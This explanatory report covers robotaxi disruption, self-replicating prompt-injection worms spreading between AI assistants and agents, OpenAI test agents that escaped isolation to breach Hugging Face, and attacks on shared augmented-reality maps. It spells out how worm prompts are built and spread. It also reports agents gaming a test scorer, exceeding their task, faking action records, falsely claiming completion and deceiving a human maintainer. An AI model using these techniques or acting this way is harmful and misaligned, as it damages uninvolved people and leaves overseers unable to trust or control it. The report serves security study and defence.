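The argument gets weaker as the number of stopped cars grows. Other drivers can usually get round one stopped car but may not get round six, and then an ambulance several streets away is also late. A company that tests its cars one at a time will not see this disruption, much of which affects people who never ordered a taxi. Smith writes that fire and police services in cities such as San Francisco are in effect subsidising the technology.

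Where a car stops also matters. SAE J3016, the industry's standard for describing driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a car should reach when it can't continue. Smith has argued for years that the definition needs a minimum requirement. In his view, a car that just pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in Level 3, which relies on a person to take over, rather than Level 4, which doesn't. A car that can reach the kerb unaided blocks far less traffic while it waits for an answer, even if the answer takes 15 minutes.

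The company can also take cars off the road before they get stuck. In December 2025 Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after the requests had surged. On 23 November 2026 it paused service in the San Francisco Bay Area at four in the morning, ahead of forecast storms and after several days of talks with the city. Pausing early keeps the streets clear, but only when somebody can forecast the danger, and passengers lose their taxis in the weather that is worst for walking.

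## Instructions that copy themselves between AI assistants

Many AI assistants read text that other assistants wrote, so a failure in one can pass directly to another. If an attacker injects an instruction that includes an order to repeat it, an assistant that obeys may send it to the next assistant, which may do the same. Researchers call such an instruction a self-replicating prompt. It could reach people the attacker has never heard of, whereas the malicious calendar invitations to Google's Gemini affected the people who received them.

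### From one inbox to the next

In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built an early example, named Morris II after the worm that spread across the internet in 1988. Morris II targets email assistants that use retrieval-augmented generation. Before such an assistant writes a reply, it searches a database of its user's past emails for the ones most relevant to the new message and gives them to the language model as background.

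Suppose an attacker emails Ben to propose a meeting and includes a self-replicating prompt further down. Ben's assistant replies and stores the exchange in its database. When Clara writes to Ben about a meeting some days later, the assistant searches the database and retrieves the attacker's email along with several others. The model follows the attacker's prompt, so the reply to Clara contains private details from Ben's other emails and a copy of the prompt. Clara's assistant stores this reply, and the next person who writes to Clara may receive the prompt too.

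Cohen and colleagues divide the prompt into three pieces of text. One piece, j, persuades the model to obey, another, r, tells it to copy the prompt into its answer, and m sets the malicious task. If G is the model and ‖ joins pieces of text, the prompt works when

G(a ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ b) → a′ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ p ‖ b′,

where p is the result of the malicious task, such as a list of phone numbers, and a, b, a′ and b′ are harmless text. Because the output contains j, r and m again, it can serve as the next assistant's input.

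The attacker only has to send one email and doesn't need to know which model the victim uses. The victim doesn't have to click on anything. But the attack works only if the assistant automatically stores, retrieves and processes incoming messages, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out. A user who read each draft before sending it would probably notice the attack, because the reply contains the whole prompt.

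Cohen and colleagues also built a version that doesn't have to wait for Clara to write. It targets assistants that use the model's answer to decide what to do with an email. The attacker puts the prompt in an attached image, and the model's answer leads the assistant to forward the message to new recipients immediately.

### How often the prompt got through

The researchers tested the retrieval version on GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, using 50 real emails from one of their own accounts, half received and half sent. They treated each received email in turn as the new message and put the attacker's email into the database with the others. They varied how many emails the assistant retrieved, from 5 to 50. The table shows the results for Gemini.

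| Emails retrieved | Attacker's email among them | Reply copies the prompt and leaks data | New infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 15 | 5–10% | 100% | One per 10 to 20 emails received |
| 20 to 30 | 20–60% | 40–80% | One per 2 to 5 |
| 35 to 50 | 65–100% | 0–30% | About one per 10 |

Retrieving more emails makes it more likely that the attacker's email reaches the model, but less likely that the model copies the prompt correctly. The prompt therefore spread fastest when the assistant retrieved a moderate number of emails. GPT-4 copied it perfectly when the assistant retrieved up to 10 emails, but only 30% to 50% of the time when it retrieved more. The researchers counted only exact copies, so the true rates may be somewhat higher. The results come from a single mailbox, and both models are long out of date.

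*Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), a later version of the study presented at the security conference CCS, used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. About one in five emails the model generated compromised a new assistant. It reports that each infected assistant compromised 20 others within one to three days. If nobody's contacts overlapped, three such generations would infect 8,000 assistants in three to nine days. Real contacts overlap a great deal, so a real outbreak would slow much earlier.

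All of this happened in a laboratory, with an email application the researchers had written. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* therefore treats the work as evidence that such a worm is feasible, not that one has spread through public email.

### A chain of agents with different tools

Companies often divide a task among several agents, only one of which reads text from outside. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested whether an attacker could reach the others through that agent. In its data-theft scenario, one agent reads a web page, email or PDF, another looks up records and a third writes and runs code. The attacker's prompt contains instructions for each role and an empty space for data. The reading agent passes the prompt on, the records agent fills the space with customers' details, and the coding agent writes a program that sends them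 to the attacker.

Meta's rule that an agent should have at most two of three dangerous capabilities might not prevent this. The reading agent handles untrusted content, the records agent has access to private data, and the coding agent can communicate with outside systems. Each agent could follow the rule even though the chain has all three capabilities. A developer would have to apply the rule to every group of agents that can pass text to one another, which is much more restrictive.

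Lee and Tiwari simulated such applications with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They tested scams, false content and links to malware using 360 pairs, each combining a user's request with an attack. They compared self-replicating prompts with ordinary injections, which don't tell agents to copy them. When agents saw only part of the earlier conversation, ordinary injections often failed to get past the second agent, and only self-replicating ones could compromise longer chains. When every agent saw the full conversation, copying mattered less because later agents could read the original attack. In longer chains, ordinary injections were even slightly better at stealing data, since agents that didn't have to copy the prompt had one less step to get wrong.

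The researchers conclude that a stronger model isn't necessarily safer, because once misled it carries out the attack more competently. Among the self-replicating attacks that failed, GPT-4o had ignored the prompt in 66% of cases, compared with 9% for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 more often tried to comply and made a mistake, such as copying only part of the prompt. These percentages cover only failed attacks, so they don't show how often each model resisted.

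In another experiment, Lee and Tiwari simulated a town of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs, and gave the prompt to one of them. It reached every agent by turn 4.7 on average in a town of 10, turn 6.3 in a town of 20 and about turn 11 in a town of 50, so spreading to five times as many agents took only a little more than twice as long.

The spread depended on a weakness in the agents' memories. Before speaking, each agent recalled three memories, chosen for how recent, relevant and important they were. A language model rated each memory's importance from 1 to 10. The attacker's prompt included an instruction to this model that raised the prompt's importance score from 1.94 to 10. Without that instruction, the infection died out after three turns. The town's developer could have stopped this attack by preventing a memory from influencing its own rating.

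### When an infection dies out

In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) worked out how fast such an infection spreads and when it stops. They simulated up to a million agents running LLaVA-1.5, an open model that accepts images. Each agent had an album of recent images. In every round, the software paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair picked an image from its album and asked the other a question about it. The other answered and added the image to its own album.

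The attacker makes small changes to an image so that the album's search function selects it whatever the conversation is about, the agent asking questions asks something harmful, and the other agent gives a harmful answer. The image spreads because agents show it to each other.

Let c be the share of agents that carry the image. If a carrier questions an agent without the image, the image passes on with probability β. Each carrier loses the image in a given round with probability γ, for example because newer images push it out of the album. Half of the agents ask questions in each round, so the share changes at the rate

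dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc.

The β term represents new carriers, and the γ term represents carriers that recover. When β is greater than 2γ, the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β, however few agents carried the image at the start. When β is 2γ or less, the infection eventually disappears. While carriers are rare, each passes the image to β/2 others per round and keeps it for 1/γ rounds on average, so it infects β/(2γ) others in total. As with the Bluetooth worm in Unitree's robots, an outbreak dies out if that number is below one.

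Suppose β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1. A filter that blocks half the transfers would lower β to 0.4, and cleaning the albums more often could raise γ to 0.25. The table shows the effects these hypothetical defences would have.

| Defence | β | γ | New infections per carrier | Final share of carriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.1 | 4 | 75% |
| Filter | 0.4 | 0.1 | 2 | 50% |
| More frequent cleaning | 0.8 | 0.25 | 1.6 | 37.5% |
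| Both | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0% |

The two defences stop the infection only when used together. If 750 of 1,000 agents carried the image when the defences began, about 209 would still carry it after 10 rounds, 95 after 20 and 16 after 50. A filter that misses half of all attacks can help to end an outbreak, even though it would be nearly useless for protecting one important assistant.

In Gu and colleagues' largest simulation, the image reached nearly all of the million agents within 27 to 31 rounds. The caption of their main figure lists one agent as the attacker's starting point, but the experiments section gives 1,024. The larger number fits the equation better. Only half of the carriers ask questions in a round, so the number of carriers can grow by at most half on average. Spreading from one agent to a million would therefore take about 34 rounds, even if carriers questioned only agents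 that did not yet have the image. Either way, time is not much of an obstacle for the attacker. The researchers calculate that infecting a billion agents would take only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million, if every transfer worked and no agent recovered.

The simulation favours the attacker because every agent runs the same model, so an image that works on one works on all of them. This is another common-mode failure. If half of the agents ran a model that resisted the image, each carrier would infect only half as many others. The simulation also assumes that agents meet at random. In an office, a few assistants exchange messages with almost everyone, and an infection could survive among them even if it would die out in a random group of the same size.

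An agent's memory affects the spread at least as much as the choice of model. LLaVA agents with short albums lose the image quickly. An email assistant that keeps every message stays infected until somebody deletes the infected ones, so its recovery rate γ is close to zero and the prompt can keep spreading even if the infection rate β is low.

### What the defences cost

Software can reduce β by detecting prompts that copy themselves. Cohen and colleagues built a filter called the Virtual Donkey, which compares a model's input with its output and blocks the output if the two are suspiciously similar. In their tests, it caught every attack and wrongly blocked 1.5% of harmless outputs. For an assistant that writes 60 emails a day, that is about one wrongly blocked email a day, which seems tolerable. An attacker could try asking each model to reword the prompt so that the output looks less like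 the input, though the instruction might be lost in the rewording.

Lee and Tiwari tried labelling each message with the name of the agent that sent it, so that the next agent wouldn't mistake it for the user's words. This reduced successful attacks by only 5%. Another defence, marking text with a special symbol, at first stopped every attack, but they then found a way round it that succeeded 76% of the time. The two defences together stopped all attacks, and labels combined with an instruction to stick to the user's request let 3% through. The combination of labels and marking may also fail against new attacks, as marking alone did. Lee and Tiwari wrote their attacks by hand, and they warn that automatically generated ones can get past such defences.

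Making agents more suspicious can also make them worse at working together. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigne-Lefebvre, 2025) measured both effects in a simulated laboratory run by seven agents, where an attacker compromises one agent and uses it to corrupt the rest. The study tested five OpenAI models, with 36 runs per condition, and compared two kinds of defence, each in two versions. One kind gave the agents general safety instructions. The other, which the paper calls a vaccine, gave them false memories of having dealt safely with a malicious message.

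With the "active" version of the vaccine, the system's robustness rose from 76.7% to 90.0%, and the vaccines did not reduce cooperation. The safety instructions reduced cooperation from 87.1% to 52.3% in one version and to 60.7% in the other. With 36 runs per condition, the gain in robustness could be partly due to chance, but the loss of cooperation is probably too large to be explained that way. An agent told to distrust strange requests will presumably refuse some legitimate ones, and a laboratory doing new work makes many requests that are strange but legitimate.

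The vaccine's success suggests that an agent learns to tell the two apart better from specific examples than from a general warning. It is still an odd defence, because it works by planting false memories. An attacker who can write to the same memory can presumably plant others that make the agent less safe.

### Files that agents read at every start

Newer models have replaced all the ones used in these early experiments, and many newer agents can edit files that they reload each time they start. An instruction in such a file takes effect in every later session, so the attacker doesn't have to rely on a search to retrieve it.

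*Mind Viruses* (2026) tested how self-replicating prompts spread through agents of this kind. The most important route was the "soul file", which an agent can edit and its software inserts into the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before anything else. Prompts that an agent stored in another file were much less likely to reach the next agent. All the prompts that the researchers had refined through repeated trials spread robustly along a chain of agents. These prompts usually included an instruction to copy them word for word, so they didn't degrade.

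Some models were much harder to infect than others. The researchers could not develop any version of the prompt that worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even when they put the prompt in the first agent's soul file, that agent refused to follow it, deleted it and warned the next one. Sonnet and another model treated self-replication as a sign that something was wrong, and Sonnet did so even when the prompt asked for something harmless. This is excellent protection, but an agent this strict might also refuse to pass on a legitimate notice that asks every recipient to forward it.

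In these tests, at least one newer model recognised the attack and helped to contain it. This contradicts the pessimistic reading of Lee and Tiwari's work, that better models mainly make better attackers. But an immune model protects a network only to the extent that people use it, and prompts still spread well among agents running other models.

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports a fully automated worm that spreads between different production frameworks, the software on which developers build agents. It too travels in files that agents load again later, sometimes on a schedule. Defences that teach a model to rank its developer's instructions above a stranger's don't directly address this route, because a stranger's text that an agent has saved in its own file can look like part of the agent's own instructions in the next session.

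An agent's owner could block this route by making the soul file read-only or requiring approval for every change. The agent could then no longer adjust its standing instructions on its own, and that ability is one reason people give agents such a file. As a compromise, the owner could let the agent write notes freely but load them as untrusted data, although models do not reliably follow such labels.

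*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) measured 14 ways of attacking a system of six agents, built to resemble one in commercial use. Four changes to the system's architecture reduced the attacks' success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. Whether a self-replicating prompt keeps spreading depends on both this rate and how many others each infected agent writes to. If the prompt succeeded with 4.2% of recipients, each infected agent would have to send it to about 24 others to sustain the outbreak, compared with three or four at 31.2%. At the lower rate, a small team of agents would be fairly safe, but an assistant that writes to a whole company's address book would still be at risk.

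### OpenClaw and Moltbook

In early 2026, agents with this kind of access moved from laboratories to people's computers. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on a user's device or in the cloud and takes requests through messaging apps. According to *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), it can use local files and programs directly, interact with other applications and agents, and install "skills", which are add-ons that other people wrote and shared in a marketplace. A mistake by the model can therefore affect the whole computer.

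The case study *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026) cites two security problems from OpenClaw's first months. Attackers used malicious skills to distribute Atomic macOS Stealer, a program that steals passwords and other private data from Macs. OpenClaw also had a flaw, CVE-2026-25253, in how it handled a web-address parameter for its gateway, the component through which the agent receives its messages.

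Neither problem required a prompt that copied itself. The malicious skills resemble the postmark-mcp connector because in both cases an attacker published an add-on and waited for victims to install it. The marketplace's operators could have checked skills before listing them, and users could have run the agent on a separate machine that didn't contain their passwords. The gateway flaw was an ordinary software error that the developers could fix.

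Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that appeared at about the same time, is better suited to self-replicating prompts than email is, because every agent that visits can read a public post, while an infected email reaches only its recipients. To spread by itself, the post would have to get agents that read it to publish the same instruction for others to read and repost.

Such an outbreak would be hard to recognise from the posts alone. Fifty agents may publish the same text because each has obeyed the one before it, because fifty people told their agents to post it, or because one person runs all fifty. An investigator would need the agents' records to show that each had read the instruction before repeating it and that no person had asked for the post. The strongest evidence for self-replicating prompts still comes from experiments, where researchers control who starts the infection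 and can follow every copy.

### Live agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, 2026) describes an experiment that fell between a laboratory simulation and ordinary use. The team put six agents on a live server on the chat service Discord. Each agent had an email account, files that persisted between conversations, unrestricted access to a command line, and instructions to help any researcher who asked. Over two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers talked to the agents, some making ordinary requests and others looking for weaknesses.

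*Agents of Chaos* reports ten vulnerabilities and six cases of safe behaviour. In one of the worst outcomes, an attacker partly took over a system. Unsafe practices also passed from one agent to another, although this is a looser kind of spread than a prompt copying itself exactly. In several cases, an agent said it had finished a task when the state of the computer showed that it had not.

False reports of this kind would make an outbreak harder to stop. If an owner asks an infected agent to delete a malicious note and the agent wrongly says it has, the owner may reconnect the agent to the others. The recovery rate in Gu and colleagues' equation would then be lower than the owner thinks. The owner could avoid this by checking the file with ordinary software, which would not rely on the agent's answer.

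The ten vulnerabilities don't show how often such failures happen in everyday use. Twenty researchers were free to probe six agents that had instructions to help every researcher, and few owners would give so many people that much influence over an agent that can use a command line. But agents that answer customers or colleagues also serve people other than their owner, and some of those people may be hostile.

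### What the connecting protocols check

Developers increasingly connect agents through common protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) links an assistant to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents built by different companies exchange messages and tasks. Developers can require credentials with either protocol, so that each side can verify which tool or agent it is dealing with. Credentials keep out impostors but, like signed messages between cars, do not stop a genuine sender such as Ben's assistant from passing on an attacker's instruction.

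The developer must therefore decide what an authenticated message can make an assistant do. Clara's assistant could accept messages from Ben's without storing them where they might later act as instructions, or it could ask Clara before sending anything that draws on them. The developer can also limit how many new recipients an assistant may write to in an hour. This would slow an infection even if nobody recognised the malicious prompt, but it would also delay a legitimate message to a large group.

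Some researchers want to add more safeguards to the protocols. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes BlockA2A, which gives agents verifiable identities, keeps records of their messages that are hard to alter, and provides a way to withdraw a compromised agent's access. The records could help an investigator find the first infected agent, and withdrawing access would stop that agent from infecting others. But somebody has to notice the infection first, and Ben, who did nothing wrong, would lose his assistant until someone had cleaned its memory. The survey's open problems include how to control the flow of information between many agents without trusting them or making it much harder for them to work together.

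## AI agents under test that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without a malicious prompt from an attacker. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which had no part in the test.

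### Impossible tasks and a message board

The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known security flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve secret data called the flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. OpenAI's technical report on the incident came out on 26 August, together with *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

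Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't give access to the flag. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up as a solved one. (The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible. If they are right, models have given correct answers to at least 70 impossible tasks, presumably by cheating.)

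The isolation failed, and agents reached both the internet and each other. They communicated by leaving notes for each other on a service from which they all installed software. On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task started the main message board by asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

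Only a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched ever used the board, but most of those that did were willing to attack Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that were active during the attack and had been on the board for at least four hours before it began, and over 90% of them took part.

### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to cheat by finding solutions online. Fortune (2026) had reported the same motive in July and quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

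The agents had little need for the answers, because within hours of starting the board they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that the scorer would check the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They spent the next few days looking for a way to get past this check. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI wasn't running the check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated.

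The two accounts of the motive overlap. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The model labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. The researchers had little time to check these labels, but their account also explains why agents that could already calculate the flags kept going.

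Keeping the solutions off the internet would have done little to stop an agent that was looking for the scorer. Telling the agents how OpenAI would score them might have removed their reason to attack, but they could then have cheated by submitting the calculated flags. OpenAI could also have left out the tasks that no model had solved, but that would have made the test worse at showing when a new model could do something earlier models couldn't.

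### Two companies investigating the same attack

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. The table is based on OpenAI's and Hugging Face's own accounts.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent use an earlier message board, and sees agents reach the internet without permission |
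| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff trace it to an ExploitGym test but advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of the shared software service, and takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents start a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents run their first commands on Hugging Face's servers |
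| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents attacked Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its agents' involvement |

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion a week before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company detected the intrusion with a language model that sorts security alerts. Its staff then had to make sense of more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. OpenAI had switched off its own filters for the agents that carried out the attack. The Hugging Face staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight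 model that they could run themselves, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as saying he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part.

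The best chance to prevent the attack was probably on 27 June, two weeks before it happened, when the staff on call knew that agents were using a message board but let the test continue. OpenAI states that its new system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but the alert would have helped only if the team had then stopped the test. OpenAI has therefore also adopted a rule that staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

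### What the agents took and changed

The agents got in using credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online and flaws in how the company processed datasets. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers for datasets, took passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. They also gained administrator-level access to one cluster of machines.

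Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered its public models or datasets. Tampering with these could have harmed anyone who downloaded them. The agents modified a private code repository and proposed a change to the company's code, but the proposed change never reached production.

The attack also affected other organisations. The agents took over a program run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base for the attack. They stored files in somebody's account on another service, which OpenAI does not name. On 19 July, six days after losing access to Hugging Face, agents took control of parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets. Some of these agents ran on a different unreleased model. They had found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, which blocking those agents had not removed.

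### How the agents worked together

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. In the test, each agent had its own task and was not instructed to help the others.

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board during its active periods. Agents often split the assignments they received and passed parts on. They also developed rules for shared resources, such as a "hold" to ask others to leave something alone and a "veto" to stop a plan.

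Some agents took risks that could only benefit the others. To learn about the scorer, an agent could set up a program that would report back after the agent had submitted its answer and stopped running. If the program malfunctioned, the agent might fail its own task. The organisers looked for agents that had little computing budget left or no longer expected to pass, and sometimes pressured them to volunteer. These programs let the group learn things that no agent could have learned alone, because an agent normally stops before the scorer starts.

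Anyone could post under any name, and on 13 July an agent accidentally impersonated another. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages in the period that Wijk and colleagues studied. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and one refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. A third vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to get around security), and the agent that had asked complied. The hacking continued despite similar objections. One agent reasoned that the task was impossible and its peers were already taking part.

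A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them alerted one. Some raised their concerns on the board instead, where the other agents were mostly working on the attack.

### Why copies of one model behave alike

The incident was partly a common-mode failure. Copies of one model, given similar impossible tasks, tended to look for the same way around them and to accept the same reasons for joining in. No attacker had to write a prompt to make agents pass it on, because the agents already tended to share what they found.

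OpenAI traces part of this tendency to training, which would put it in Schroeder de Witt's category of harm from what an agent has learned. The company trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool learned to communicate through improvised channels, and the training rewarded them for it. In one training run for the research model, unauthorised communication stayed about as common, but more serious forms of it, such as sharing data, rose sharply. Training also rewarded agents for solving tasks by breaking into parts of their environment they were not supposed to use.

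OpenAI calls the attack an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The attack was rare in its scale and its victim, but many of the steps leading to it had already happened at least once, which makes the combination look less rare. According to OpenAI's own timeline, agents had used a message board and reached the internet during training in May, and had taken over the shared service in June.

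Wijk and colleagues believe that the group of agents achieved things that even a very long-running single agent probably couldn't have. They are less sure how much the coordination helped, because some of it produced nothing useful. For example, agents repeatedly made wrong predictions about when their virtual machines would next restart.

### How reliable the accounts are

The intrusion is well established, because Hugging Face detected it independently and its evidence matched OpenAI's. The evidence about the agents' motives is weaker, because it comes from transcripts that OpenAI selected and supplied.

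OpenAI also set the investigation's scope, which excluded the events in May and on 19 July. The company could remove non-public information from the published report, but Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They took no payment but accepted computing credits worth about $400,000. They could not run the research model themselves.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices, far too little time to read more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They had to give most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. One did not mention that an attacking agent had written a harmless-sounding description for a malicious code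 change. The researchers did not catch the model lying, but they are not confident they would have noticed if it had.

The agents had also learned to falsify the records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked results. The fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests aimed at deceiving the scorer, but more skilful ones would have been harder to find.

OpenAI argues that its public products are much safer than the agents in the test. In preliminary experiments after the incident, adding the instructions and surrounding software from its products made models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. The filters that OpenAI had switched off would probably also have blocked many of the agents' actions. The hundredfold reduction is a large improvement for a single agent, but it may help less when thousands run at once and any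 agent that finds a way in can show the others.

It is also unclear how close the research model was to release. In July, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI had described it as a "pre-release" model even more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. In August, OpenAI called the model a prototype it had never intended to release. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the model might still have influenced public models, for example by generating their training data.

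### Tests on the live internet in Britain

In July 2026, AI agents being tested by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The institute had switched off the agents' safeguards. One agent used false identities to pressure a human software maintainer, who refused. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI later described incidents involving the institute as separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

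The agents on OpenAI's message board had decided against emailing a dataset's owner, but this agent deceived and pressured the maintainer. A developer therefore can't assume that agents willing to break into computers won't manipulate people. Like Hugging Face, the maintainer had not agreed to be part of the test. Anyone who runs such a test with internet access is relying partly on strangers to refuse what the agents ask of them.

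## False and misplaced objects in shared augmented reality

Augmented reality adds virtual objects to a live view of the surroundings, seen through a headset or on a phone screen. A technician can leave a virtual arrow at a valve, and a colleague can see it there the next day because both devices use a common map, usually kept on a server. An attacker who sends the server false pictures or a false position may be able to put an object where it doesn't belong, or view one meant only for people in a certain room. This doesn't require breaking into the server or anyone's headset.

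### How two devices agree on a place

Each device measures positions from its own starting point, so two phones give the same desk different coordinates. They need a shared coordinate frame to show a virtual object in the same place.

Cloud Anchors, a Google service for app developers, provides such a frame. The first user moves a phone around the desk while its camera records distinctive features, such as the corners of a keyboard. According to Google, the service builds a three-dimensional map of these features and returns an identifier for an anchor, a fixed point to which the app can attach objects. The app shares the identifier with other users. When one of them points a phone's camera at the desk, the service compares the features in view with the stored map to calculate that phone's position and orientation relative to the anchor.

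Suppose the app places an arrow at position p, measured from the anchor. A phone that has matched the map receives a rotation R and a shift t, and draws the arrow at

R p + t

in its own coordinates. Everyone uses the same p, but each device has its own R and t. A false p therefore misleads everybody, while an error in one device's R or t misleads only its user. Errors in R matter more the further an object is from the anchor. If the rotation is off by 5.7 degrees, an arrow 20 metres from the anchor appears two metres out of place, but an arrow one metre from it is off by only 10 centimetres.

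With Apple's ARKit, the person who starts a session shares a map directly with those who join, according to *A Monocular SLAM-based Multi-User Positioning System with Image Occlusion in Augmented Reality* (2024). *SHARE* (2026) describes a design in which robots and augmented-reality devices each build a local map and send selected camera frames to a nearby server, which merges the maps when it detects an overlap. In all these systems, the map and the objects attached to it form the shared state, the data that several users read and write.

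### A photograph instead of the room

*That Doesn't Go There* (Slocum, Zhang et al., 2024) describes attacks on the shared state of three commercial platforms, two from Google and one from Meta. The attacker is an ordinary user with an unmodified app and some pictures of the target place. In a read attack, the attacker remotely views a virtual object, such as a whiteboard of company secrets that only people in one office should see. In a write attack, the attacker remotely places a virtual object at a site, such as a sign saying that it is safe to dig.

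In a test of Cloud Anchors, researchers pointed a phone at a photograph of the target location displayed on a computer monitor. The service found matching visual features and treated the phone as if it were at that location. An attacker also has to join the session, but this is easy because the app usually contains the developer's credentials already, and the room code is a number that by default starts at 1 and goes up by one each session.

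Slocum and colleagues tried this in six places, from an office desk to an outdoor pool. They made 16 attempts of each kind in each place, then repeated them after adding objects so that the scene no longer matched the photograph well. The table combines the results from all six places.

| Attack on Cloud Anchors | Scene unchanged | Scene with extra objects |
|---|---|---|
| Reading an object | 76 of 96 (79%) | 56 of 96 (58%) |
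| Placing an object | 56 of 96 (58%) | 48 of 96 (50%) |
| Placing an object, with a trigger at the site | 78 of 96 (81%) | 73 of 96 (76%) |

The paper's text gives a success rate of about half for reading, but its counts come to 69% overall. Placing an object is harder because the service needs views from several angles, and a flat photograph offers few. Success also depended on the location. In unchanged scenes, placing an object worked in 31 of 32 attempts at the pool and a barbecue area, but in only 1 of 16 in a garden, where the service found too few flat surfaces. Legitimate users have the same trouble in such a garden.

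The trigger in the last row was a marked sheet of paper with a spinner on it, which the researchers put beside the monitor and later at the real site. An attacker could use a trigger to choose when victims see the false object. This one raised the success rate to 90% or more outside the garden, but it gave poor control over timing, because victims still saw the object about half the time without it.

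### False coordinates on street maps

Google's Geospatial API covers streets around the world and locates a phone using its satellite position and camera. The researchers placed 23 virtual objects around a campus, then tried to view them from elsewhere using photographs shown on a monitor and an app that reports a false position. The attack always worked in fewer than three tries when the phone was half a metre from the monitor, but success fell sharply at greater distances. The researchers did not try to alter the map, because Google builds it from its own Street View images and ordinary users can't add to it.

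Anyone can upload photographs to Mapillary, Meta's street map. With the company's permission, Slocum and colleagues uploaded 15 sequences of photographs with false coordinates to a closed test area. Mapillary accepted all of them. It screened uploads for undesirable content but did not check whether photographs were taken at their stated coordinates.

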